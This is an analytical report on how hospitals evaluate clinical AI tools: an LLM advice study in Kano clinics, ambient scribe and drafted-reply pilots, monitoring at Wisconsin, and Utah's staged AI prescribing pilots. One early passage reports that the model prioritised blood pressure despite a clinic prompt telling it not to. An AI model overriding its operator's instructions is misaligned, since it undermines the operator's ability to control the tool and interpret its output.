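Abaluck and colleagues publish one of the model's replies, about a woman with a painful joint in her right leg. Her blood pressure was 163/107, and the health worker had chosen naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model advised measuring her blood pressure again and, if it was still high, treating it before giving naproxen. It also suggested checking the joint for swelling, redness and stiffness. The paper does not report what happened to her next, so the rest of this example is invented.

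Suppose the second reading is also high. The health worker replaces naproxen with paracetamol and adds amlodipine, a blood pressure medicine. The physician also prescribes paracetamol but does not start amlodipine, because pain can raise blood pressure and the woman says she cannot come back for a check.

The physician could rate the assisted plan as more or less harmful than the unassisted one, because its painkiller is safer but the physician considers the amlodipine premature. If these differences seem to balance out, the physician will rate the two plans as equally harmful.

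The researchers compare each plan with the physician's prescription. The unassisted plan includes naproxen, which the physician did not prescribe, and omits paracetamol, which the physician did. The assisted plan includes paracetamol and so omits nothing, but it still has one extra medicine, amlodipine instead of naproxen, so it scores no better on extra medicines.

The laboratory tests do not help to choose between the plans, because both are correct not to treat the woman for malaria, infection or anaemia. She has no fever, urinary symptoms or lasting tiredness.

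An academic reviewer compares two plans for a patient whose blood pressure is 163/107, and only the assisted plan includes treatment for it. The reviewer clearly prefers that plan because untreated high blood pressure can lead to a stroke years later.

The physician and the reviewer could both defend their judgments. Better blinding or more patients would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much a possible stroke in ten years should count in a visit about a painful leg, and whether starting treatment will benefit a patient who may not return.

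The clinic's prompt instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority and address it only if there were signs of a severe heart condition. In the published reply, the model put blood pressure first anyway, with some justification, since naproxen could make the problem worse. But if the model often did this, the academic reviewers may have been rewarding advice that it had been instructed to leave out. A team revising the tool would need to establish what the clinic wants for these patients before deciding whether to correct the model or the prompt.

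### Satisfied health workers

After each patient, the health workers answered questions about the model's comments. They said the comments helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and improved their notes in 95%. When they left the study, 17 of 19 said they trusted the model's advice, and all 19 wanted to use it in future.

The health workers may have been right about their notes, but their answers about care are hard to reconcile with the ratings of the physicians, who saw no difference in harm between the two plans for half of the patients. A health worker who adds a forgotten instruction or a plausible test has good reason to feel that the plan is better but, unlike the physician, usually doesn't find out what else was wrong with it.

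Reports of errors were even less informative. Health workers reported an error by the model in only about three of 642 cases. Yet in the exit survey, 10 of 18 said its comments had contained errors, so at least seven of these ten had never reported one. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the form discouraged reporting because it required a written explanation. A hospital could avoid this by letting users flag an error with one click and asking for details later.

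A typical pilot would have recorded the high satisfaction and the frequent changes to prescriptions, and might have had experts compare some notes. All this evidence would have supported wider use. The doubts came from the second consultations and the laboratory tests, which most pilots don't include.

### Whether health workers filtered out bad advice

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes. Abaluck and colleagues told the health workers that the model's comments might be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. To find out how well this worked, the researchers had GPT-5 list the model's recommendations, judge whether each would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and check whether the health worker had followed it.

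The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed 34% of the recommendations. The published averages also show how often they followed each kind:

| Subject of the recommendation | Number per patient | Followed, if it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
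|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.97 | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.92 | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.64 | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 1.16 | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 3.76 | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers were barely more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one. They were better at telling the two apart for prescriptions and advice to patients, but had almost no ability to do so for tests. Because the model made more unhelpful than helpful recommendations about tests, following them tended to move the health workers' plans away from the physician's.

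Better filtering would have helped, but the advice itself was also weak. The model's prescription recommendations were almost evenly divided between helpful and unhelpful, so health workers who followed all of them would have gained little. In a preliminary analysis, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) started instead with the differences between the two clinicians' plans. The model's advice addressed fewer than 10% of these differences, and health workers acted on it for only 3%.

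Health workers followed fewer than a quarter of the recommendations about history and examination, although these were the most common kind and could have supplied information that the notes lacked. Asking another question or examining a joint takes more work than adding a line to a prescription. The patient had also already finished one consultation and had another to come, so health workers may have seen little point in continuing.

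These percentages use the physician's plan as the standard, and that plan was sometimes wrong. If the model recommended an anaemia test that the physician had not ordered, the analysis would count the recommendation as unhelpful even if the patient was anaemic. The figures for tests may therefore make both the model and the health workers look worse than they were.

Physicians answering questions in their own specialty were much better at telling good advice from bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. The physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. Their accuracy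 rose from 71% to 83%. The task was easier than the one in Kano because each question had one correct answer and the physicians didn't have to work out what to ask a patient.

Even these physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The difference is large, though there were few cases. Citations like those Stanford planned for ChatEHR may therefore help clinicians accept good advice but also make some bad advice harder to reject.

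### How far the results apply

The health workers were working beyond their usual role. They said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, and the on-site physicians considered a third of all 660 patients seriously ill. A model might be more useful for the simpler cases that these workers normally handle alone. However, the clinics had trained the workers in their own protocols, and Sautmann and colleagues consider them better trained than average. Less experienced workers might have more to gain, but they might also be less able to reject bad advice.

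The health workers also knew that nobody would carry out their plans. They may have added tests more readily than they would in practice, because a test that is never done costs the patient nothing and keeps nobody waiting. They also had no patients pressing them for an antibiotic and no reason to increase the clinic's sales. A model might help health workers resist such pressure, but this study could not have shown that. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is less common, so it provides little evidence about how the tool would affect malaria treatment in the months when malaria is more common.

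Because the consultations were separate, patients may have told the physician things they had not told the health worker, which would make both of the health worker's plans look worse. This gap affects the two plans equally, so it should not bias the comparison between them, but the model could not have corrected errors that came from the missing information.

The physicians also agreed with the academic reviewers about short-term harm barely more often than chance would predict. As at Penda, any random error in the ratings would make a real improvement look smaller. Such error can't explain the weak results on matching plans and on wrong treatment, because they don't depend on those ratings.

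In a version of the paper published by the World Bank, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries." That conclusion is broad for a study of two clinics run by one company in one city. The evidence is much stronger that this particular tool should not be expected to improve treatment in these clinics.

The study tested one small model, now more than two years old, with one prompt and one round of comments. A newer model would probably give better advice on prescriptions and tests, but it would also have to get health workers to ask more questions to make up for a poor patient history. A pilot could test this by having the model request the missing information before the health worker writes a plan, while the patient is still in the room.

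## Draft replies and ambient scribes, and the time they save

Hospitals use decision support to improve care, which is hard to measure. They usually introduce documentation tools to save clinicians time, which is easier to measure because the EHR already logs how long clinicians spend on notes and messages. A pilot can therefore compare the time clinicians think they saved with the change in logged time, and the two often differ widely.

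### Stanford's drafted replies

Stanford Health Care ran an early five-week pilot of drafted replies in July and August 2023, with 162 clinicians in primary care and digestive medicine. When a patient wrote to the clinic online, GPT-4 drafted a reply using the message, the last clinic note and a few details such as age and allergies. The clinician could start from the draft or from a blank reply.

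Clinicians reported less strain. Among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. But according to the logs, clinicians took an average of 12 seconds longer per reply than in the five weeks before the pilot, a difference that chance could explain.

One reason is that clinicians seldom used the drafts. On average, each clinician used 20% of the drafts available, but this average gives someone who answered three messages as much weight as someone who answered 300. Only about one in nine of the 12,844 replies began with a draft. The logs rule out an average saving of more than about six seconds per reply, but each reply that used a draft could still have saved roughly 40 seconds.

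The low use also makes it harder to credit the tool with the survey results. Some clinicians may have found it easier to write a reply after reading a draft they then discarded. But the pilot had no comparison group, and more than half of the clinicians did not complete both surveys.

In digestive medicine, nurses sent most of the replies and would generally recommend the tool, while physicians and nurse practitioners on balance would not. A hospital with few licences could reasonably start with its nurses.

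### Hours reported and minutes logged

Ambient scribes draft the whole visit note, so they can save more time than draft replies can. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month pilot at Hawaii Pacific Health in which 79 volunteers used a scribe from the company Abridge. The number of volunteers who reported spending at least eight hours a week in the EHR outside clinic hours fell from 25 before the pilot to six at the end.

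The survey's answers fall into three groups: eight hours or more a week, four to seven, and three or less. If these groups averaged 9, 5.5 and 1.5 hours, the overall average fell by more than two hours a week, from about 4.8 to 2.6.

The logs show a much smaller change. The researchers analysed them only for the 45 clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, who probably had the most to gain. Time on notes fell by 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour in a five-day week. Logged work outside normal hours fell by 3.6 minutes a day, or about 18 minutes a week, which could be due to chance. Harvey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scribe reduced time in the EHR outside work hours.

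Part of the gap comes from how after-hours work is defined. On weekdays, the log counts work as after-hours only before 7 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m. A clinician who sees the last patient at 4 p.m. and then writes notes until 5:30 might report 90 minutes of after-hours work that the log doesn't count. But even if the whole daily saving of 13.6 minutes came from time like this, it would account for only about half of the reported saving.

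Clinicians may also judge how long a task takes by how much effort it requires. Their ratings of how mentally demanding note-writing was fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a 20-point scale, and Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe may relieve mental work even when it saves little time. That would be a benefit, but a hospital should not budget for it as hours saved.

Clinicians also felt better able to give patients their full attention, with average ratings rising from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Patients noticed little difference. The share who said their clinician definitely listened carefully was 92.6% before the pilot and 93.2% during it for frequent users of the scribe, though scores this high left little room to improve.

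In *Shifts in emergency physicians’ attitudes toward large language model-based documentation*, Lee, Song and colleagues surveyed eight emergency physicians at Severance Hospital in Seoul about a tool that drafts discharge notes from the record. The physicians recalled spending 128 seconds on each note before the pilot and 43 seconds with the tool five weeks into it. Nobody can check the first figure, because the hospital's software had not recorded when physicians started each note before the pilot. Hospitals should start logging these times well before a pilot begins.

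Surveys of burnout have shown large improvements too. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, the share of respondents with burnout fell from 51% to 29% six weeks after they received a scribe, according to *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*. The study had no comparison group, and the number of respondents fell from about 265 at six weeks to 192 at twelve. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered several health systems, 40% of participants did not complete both surveys. The missing respondents may include clinicians who stopped using the scribe.

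### Volunteers and unusually heavy months

Volunteer bias arises when people who choose to join a pilot differ from those who don't. Volunteers may like new software, or they may have more paperwork than their colleagues and so more to gain. Some hospitals also pick enthusiasts deliberately. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* reports that Sutter Health in California chose 100 clinicians for its pilot and made sure to include clinical leaders or informatics champions. Results from such participants, even if accurate for them, may be too optimistic for other clinicians.

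Regression to the mean can also make a tool appear to help when it doesn't. When people join a pilot because things have been unusually bad, things will usually get better even without the tool.

Suppose a hospital has 100 physicians who each average 60 minutes a day on notes over the long run. In any month, by chance, a quarter of them have a heavy month of 80 minutes a day, half have an ordinary month of 60 and a quarter have a light month of 40. At the end of October, the hospital asks for volunteers to try a scribe. Twenty physicians who have just had a heavy month sign up, along with five who have had an ordinary one. The supplier is late, so nobody has a scribe in November.

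| Group | October | November, without a scribe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 volunteers | 76 minutes | 60 minutes | −16 |
| 75 other physicians | 55 minutes | 60 minutes | +5 |

The volunteers' time falls by 21% although nothing has changed. If the scribe had arrived on time and had no effect, a before–after study would have shown a false saving of 16 minutes a day. Adding the other physicians as a comparison group would increase the false saving to 21 minutes, because all the light months are in that group.

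If the hospital instead gave the scribe to a random half of the volunteers, times in both halves would fall by about 16 minutes, and the difference between them would be close to zero. A longer baseline would also help, because heavy and light months mostly cancel out over a year.

Something similar may have happened at the University of Chicago Medical Center. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared 125 clinicians who volunteered for a three-month pilot with 478 who did not use the scribe. The volunteers initially took much longer to complete a visit's record, with a median of 24.4 hours compared with 16.9 for the other clinicians. The volunteers' median then fell to 17.3 hours, while the other clinicians' rose slightly to 17.7.

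The researchers then gave more weight to volunteers and non-users who resembled each other in specialty, skill with the EHR and earlier working habits. After this, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how quickly they completed records, but volunteers still saved 1.8 minutes of writing time per appointment, or 16%. Weighting can balance only what the researchers measured, however, and they did not measure how much each clinician wanted the scribe. They also left out volunteers who never used it, which could overstate the benefit across everyone who received a licence.

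### Randomised trials at UCLA and Wisconsin

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned physicians to one of two commercial scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to no scribe. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a stepped-wedge trial of Abridge's scribe at the University of Wisconsin. Participants were randomly assigned to start using the scribe in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

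| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties | 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| Use of the scribe | Nabla 30% of visits, DAX 34% | Median of 71% of notes |
| Logged time on notes | Nabla −9.5%; DAX −1.7%, not significant | −20 minutes per eight-hour day |
| Burnout measure | Exhaustion, scale of 0 to 4: Nabla −0.23, DAX −0.32 | Exhaustion and disengagement, scale of 1 to 5: −0.44 |
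| Errors | Physicians noticed significant inaccuracies "occasionally"; one mild adverse event | Average accuracy rating of 4.44 out of 5 |

The UCLA trial shows why a comparison group matters. According to the trade magazine 24x7, Nabla's users cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group's time also fell, from 4:22 to 4:04. In a before–after study of Nabla's users alone, the whole 41-second drop would have looked like the scribe's effect, though about 18 seconds of it would probably have happened anyway.

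The remaining 23 seconds are an average over all visits, and physicians used Nabla in fewer than a third of them. If all the time saved came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each. The trial does not show that Nabla saves more time than DAX, because the uncertainty ranges for the two products overlap widely (17.2% to 1.8% less time for Nabla, and 9.4% less to 5.9% more for DAX).

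DAX's users reported at least as much relief as Nabla's, although the logs show no clear time saving for them. The scribe may have made writing less tiring without making it faster. But physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who wanted to keep it had a reason to report that it helped. Random assignment can't remove this bias. In a Stanford pilot without a control group, exhaustion fell by a similar amount, 0.33 on the same scale, although clinicians rarely used the draft replies. The UCLA researchers call for larger trials to confirm the results on burnout.

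The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that the Wisconsin trial found a statistically significant reduction in burnout. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main measure, rose slightly, but the rise was not significant. The share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, much like the fall in burnout at Mass General Brigham. Here at least, a trial gives the enthusiastic surveys some support, though in this trial too, everyone knew who had the scribe.

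The Wisconsin team also found that logged time can be misleading. To compare people with different schedules, it scaled each person's time to an eight-hour day of seeing patients. Someone who saw patients for one hour and then did two hours of other work in the EHR would be recorded as doing 16 hours of that work per eight-hour day. After the team removed the most extreme 3% of values, the reduction in work outside normal hours was about 11 minutes and no longer significant. The saving in time on notes remained significant after a similar check.

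Even in these trials, most participants were probably keener than average to use a scribe. The Wisconsin trial admitted only people who were willing to use it and had completed the training. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital gave the scribe to people who never asked for it.

Neither trial reports how often the scribes made errors. The UCLA trial relied on physicians' general impressions. The Wisconsin trial's average of 4.44 comes from ratings of 7,966 notes, and the average could be that high even if a few notes contained a dangerous mistake. In Hawaii, clinicians rated 12 of 494 notes (2.4%) as not at all accurate, but their ratings could reflect only the errors they noticed. Tortus AI's reviewers checked every sentence against a transcript, which gave them a much better chance of finding errors that clinicians might miss.

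### Five hospitals and an emergency department

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received an ambient scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. At four of them, eligible clinicians chose whether to have one. The researchers compared how each group's time changed and found that having a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled visits.

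Regression to the mean can distort this kind of comparison, but it is less of a worry here because clinicians' time had changed in much the same way as their colleagues' in most of the months before they received the scribe. There was also no obvious jump just before they joined.

Stanford's emergency department introduced the scribe DAX Copilot in stages. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 months of its use and 10,344 visits, each handled by one of 100 senior physicians. The physicians used the scribe in 18% of these visits. When they did, they spent about 73 seconds less per visit on documentation during the shift, after adjustment for the urgency of the case, the patient's location in the department, and the physician's usual speed.

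The physicians decided for each patient whether to use the scribe, and they tended to choose simpler cases. Video visits made up 30% of the visits with the scribe but only 10% of the others, and fewer of the patients with the scribe had arrived by ambulance. Statistical adjustment can account for these recorded differences, but not for a physician's sense that a patient will be easy to write up.

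Preiksaitis and colleagues tested whether the physicians had simply chosen easier patients by looking at work that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders and answering messages. Easier patients should have reduced the time spent on that work too, but it mostly didn't fall. This is useful evidence, although a patient with a simple story may still need many tests.

They also randomly shuffled the "with scribe" and "without scribe" labels among each physician's visits 200 times, and the average difference fell to less than a second. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the original difference. They take it as evidence against selective use, but shuffling also breaks any link between the scribe and easy patients, so the result would be close to zero however selectively physicians had used the scribe.

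| Site | Comparison | Logged time on notes | Logged work outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Before and after, frequent users only | −13.6 minutes a day | −3.6 minutes a day, not significant |
| Chicago | Similar non-users | −1.8 minutes per appointment | No significant change |
| Five health systems | Non-users' change over time | −16 minutes per eight scheduled hours | −3 minutes, not significant |
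| UCLA, Nabla | Random control group | −9.5% | Not given |
| Wisconsin | Random order of access | −20 minutes per eight-hour day | −11 minutes, not significant without outliers |
| Stanford emergency department | Visits without the scribe | −73 seconds per visit | +9 seconds per visit |

The logged results are fairly consistent across studies: scribes seem to save a modest amount of writing time, and any effect on work outside normal hours is small or uncertain. The before–after figure from Hawaii is no larger than the one from Wisconsin's randomised trial, so weak study designs did not obviously inflate the logged savings. Frequency of use may explain some of the differences, since Wisconsin's participants used their scribe more than twice as often as UCLA's. There is a larger discrepancy between the logged results and what clinicians report.

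A hospital should still expect its own results to vary. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which combines earlier studies, finds low-certainty evidence that scribes save documentation time. It also estimates that a new study's result for burnout would probably fall within a range that includes no improvement.

### Why saved minutes may not become visits or rest

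Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that saving 73 seconds per visit would add up to about 24 minutes over a shift with 20 patients. This assumes that the physician uses the scribe for all 20. At the actual rate of 18%, the physician would use it for fewer than four patients and save about four and a half minutes.

Like the time Stanford credited to ChatEHR, those minutes are saved in small amounts. A clinic books patients in fixed slots, often weeks ahead, so finishing each note a minute or two early doesn't make room for another visit.

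In the study of five health systems, clinicians with a scribe provided 0.49 more visits a week relative to their colleagues, mostly because their visits declined less. Their weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, while their colleagues' fell from 26.3 to 24.5. The additional income was about $167 per clinician per month, before the cost of the scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues note that none of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients.

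Some of that income may come from higher charges for the same appointments, which a fuller note can justify. The University of California, San Francisco, also found that physicians with scribes billed for more work, but says it is unclear how much of the increase came from additional care and how much from changes in coding.

Clinicians may not get more rest either. In the five health systems, documentation time fell by 16 minutes, but total time in the EHR fell by only about 13. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spend some of the saved time checking drafts, answering messages and reviewing test results. In Stanford's emergency department, the nine extra seconds after the shift may come from physicians editing drafts later instead of writing notes at the time. Answering messages sooner may benefit patients, but it wouldn't let clinicians go home earlier.

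Wisconsin's clearest financial gain came from replacing human scribes. After the trial, the health system expanded the ambient scribe to 556 clinicians, while the number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. The clinicians who gave up human scribes may have lost time. Mass General Brigham's *Research news and discoveries* reports that, in a study of 198,000 emergency visits, human scribes saved physicians about 3.3 minutes per note, far more than the 73 seconds an ambient scribe saved at Stanford. The hospitals differ, but an administrator who wants to replace human scribes should compare the software with them, not with unaided typing.

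A hospital that wants more visits or shorter days would have to change its schedules. For example, it could give a random half of scribe users one more appointment per session, let the other half finish 20 minutes earlier, and check whether either group then ends up working in the evening.

### How Wisconsin monitored its scribe

Before the trial, Wisconsin tested the scribe with 20 clinicians for more than three months. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* that the hospital had simplified its note template to make room for the scribe's text, removing an automatic list of every diagnosis from the visit. The list had reminded clinicians to document each diagnosis, and without it the accuracy of diagnostic coding fell from 79% to 35% during testing. After the team restored the list and retrained users, accuracy returned to 80%.

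The fault was in the template around the language model, and the model itself had not become worse, so neither a new prompt nor a test of the model alone would have solved the problem. Measuring time savings would not have revealed it, because a note with missing diagnoses can be quicker to write.

The team had also built a statistical alarm for problems like this. Every two weeks, it compared the past two weeks with the two before on three measures: how often clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent on notes, and how much they worked outside normal hours. During the trial, it could also compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it. If a measure changed significantly, staff would look for the cause.

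When the team tested the alarm on the period of the template change, all three measures worsened. Time on notes rose by about 26 minutes a day, and use fell by seven percentage points. But the uncertainty range for each measure included zero change, so none would have met the team's standard for an alarm. A manual review of 797 visits revealed the fault. With only 20 clinicians, an alarm strict enough to avoid false warnings may miss even a large problem, so a small pilot needs people to read notes.

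Professional coders spent almost 600 hours reading notes, however, so the team built a second language model to check the coding. Its scores for whole notes correlated closely with the coders' scores, but it found only about two-thirds of the individual codes. It also gave weak notes lower scores, with a lower quartile of 2 out of 10 compared with the coders' 5. A hospital would have to set separate warning levels for such a model and keep checking some notes by hand.

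The hospital also set a minimum level of use, 48% of eligible notes, to help decide who should have a licence. Staff contacted people who used the scribe little and offered them individual help. Several of the 20 clinicians would probably have fallen below this minimum, since a quarter of them were below 51%. Afshar and colleagues nevertheless describe it as three standard deviations below the mean, which suggests that almost nobody would fall below it. Interpreting low use as a lack of effort is also risky, because a scribe may suit some kinds of visit less well. In Hawaii, pediatricians used the scribe for 40% of their notes on average and family doctors for 73%, although the difference was not statistically significant.

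Monitoring has to continue after the pilot because the supplier can change the software at any time. Afshar and Baumann point out that the scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2, and that the hospital may get no notice of an update. The trial's result is therefore an average over whatever versions the supplier provided during those 24 weeks.

Teams can learn more from errors if they sort them by type before changing anything. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues did this with recordings of simulated ward rounds. Physicians marked each fact as correct, partly wrong, invented or missing from the draft notes. Missing facts were the main problem, especially in the treatment plan, so the team added a required section for orders and medicines. Switching to a newer model with the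 same final prompt raised accuracy from 69% to 80% on five cases, one of which the team had used to write the prompt.

Clinicians' edits can't replace this sorting, since many reflect style or facts learned after the visit. In Hawaii, clinicians said that 84% of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. This is an encouraging sign that editing takes little effort, but a one-word change can correct a tenfold dose error, and a clinician may leave a note unedited because they never read it.

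Wisconsin's rules cover when staff should investigate and who should decide what to do next, but the main text of its playbook sets no level of clinical error at which the hospital would switch the scribe off. A stopping rule works best if the hospital writes it before launch. The rule might pause the scribe in a department after any confirmed case of one patient's text reaching another's chart, or if reviewers find serious errors in more than two of 100 randomly chosen signed notes. Signed notes are the right ones to check because they contain the errors that clinicians missed.

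## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and what error-free cases prove

In the pilots described so far, a clinician could reject the model's output before it affected a patient. Utah is testing AI systems that may eventually issue prescriptions without a clinician approving them first. The companies begin with a physician checking every prescription and loosen the checks as cases accumulate, so the plan depends on how much a run of error-free cases can prove.

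### Renewals and new acne prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. State and federal law don't normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

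Doctronic, a health chatbot company, runs the first prescribing pilot. The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

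The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a more recent dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the medicine calls for. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise, a physician decides whether to renew the prescription.

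Doctronic calls this a "multi-agent AI system". The company must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, and it uses a language model to review every conversation, so language models very probably conduct the interviews too.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot permits 191 drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reports that it excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. But the agreement's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium, and physicians normally monitor both with blood tests. The AI has to rely largely on the patient's account of those tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's electronic health record.

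In October 2026, Utah added several pilots, including one in which Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the acne pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. It is unclear whether this system uses a language model. Nolla Health is recruiting clinicians for its *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis*, a study of AI that interviews patients and diagnoses from images, but the acne app may work differently.

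Nolla's stages below come from the company's announcement, as quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approval before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
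| Review of a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Conditions for the next stage | Named measures without pass marks | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval |

Accounts of both pilots differ on important details. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's final sample as weekly. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives Doctronic's first stage as 250 renewals in each drug class rather than 250 patients in total. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so by Dinsmore's account the first stage would cover at least 2,250 renewals.

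*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported in November that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic request. This may be because fewer than 250 patients had used the service, because patients are counted separately for each drug class, or because the state was not satisfied. Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on how often physicians agreed with the AI, but the state's main public defence of the pilot, a letter of April 2026, contains no such figures.

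### Reasons for stages, and objections

Running the pilot in stages limits how many patients are exposed to the AI before anyone knows how it handles real requests. It also offers a way to stop having physicians check every renewal. If they had to do so indefinitely, the pilot would save them little time. Doctronic's argument for the pilot is that Utah has too few physicians, and all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

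In April 2026, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first stage, but it doesn't apply to the later stages, in which the AI issues the renewal before any physician sees it.

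The first stage also can't show how patients would fare with the AI alone. If the reviewing physicians stop three dangerous prescriptions and no patient is harmed, the pilot still meets a target of no serious adverse events. The three stopped prescriptions are the evidence about the AI. Utah has each disagreement between Doctronic's AI and a physician scored for risk. These scores are more informative than an agreement rate, which counts a dangerous dose and a slightly different cream equally.

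Agreement can be high because most requests are easy. If physicians would approve 96 of 100 renewal requests, software that approved all 100 would agree with them 96% of the time and miss all four patients who needed a physician. Doctronic must report agreement separately for requests the AI accepted and those it refused. This would expose the problem, because software that approves everything would have no refusals.

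### The limit after a run without errors

Suppose every prescription has the same independent probability p of containing an error, and reviewers notice every error. The chance of seeing no errors in n prescriptions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the error rate were any higher, a run of that length without errors would happen less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n for large n.

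| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100, Nolla's first stage | 3.0% |
| 250, Doctronic's first stage | 1.2% |
| 500, Nolla's first two stages | 0.6% |
| 1,250, Doctronic's first two stages | 0.24% |

A run of 100 error-free cases is compatible with a true rate of 300 faulty prescriptions in every 10,000, but also with a rate close to zero. A system that makes an error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making none in 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in 500.

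Both stages can easily miss rarer harms. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, Nolla would have about a 61% chance of seeing no such harm in 500 patients.

The same arithmetic applies to the evidence Doctronic offered beforehand. Its proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which the AI produced no "clinical hallucinations" in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The upper limit is again 0.6%, and it applies to urgent care rather than renewals.

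Nolla's agreement target is less strict than requiring every case to be error-free. With 95 agreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements will be harmless, so that figure isn't a limit on dangerous errors. But nobody has established what rate would be good enough. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying "We don't know" whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be acceptable in software that detects sepsis.

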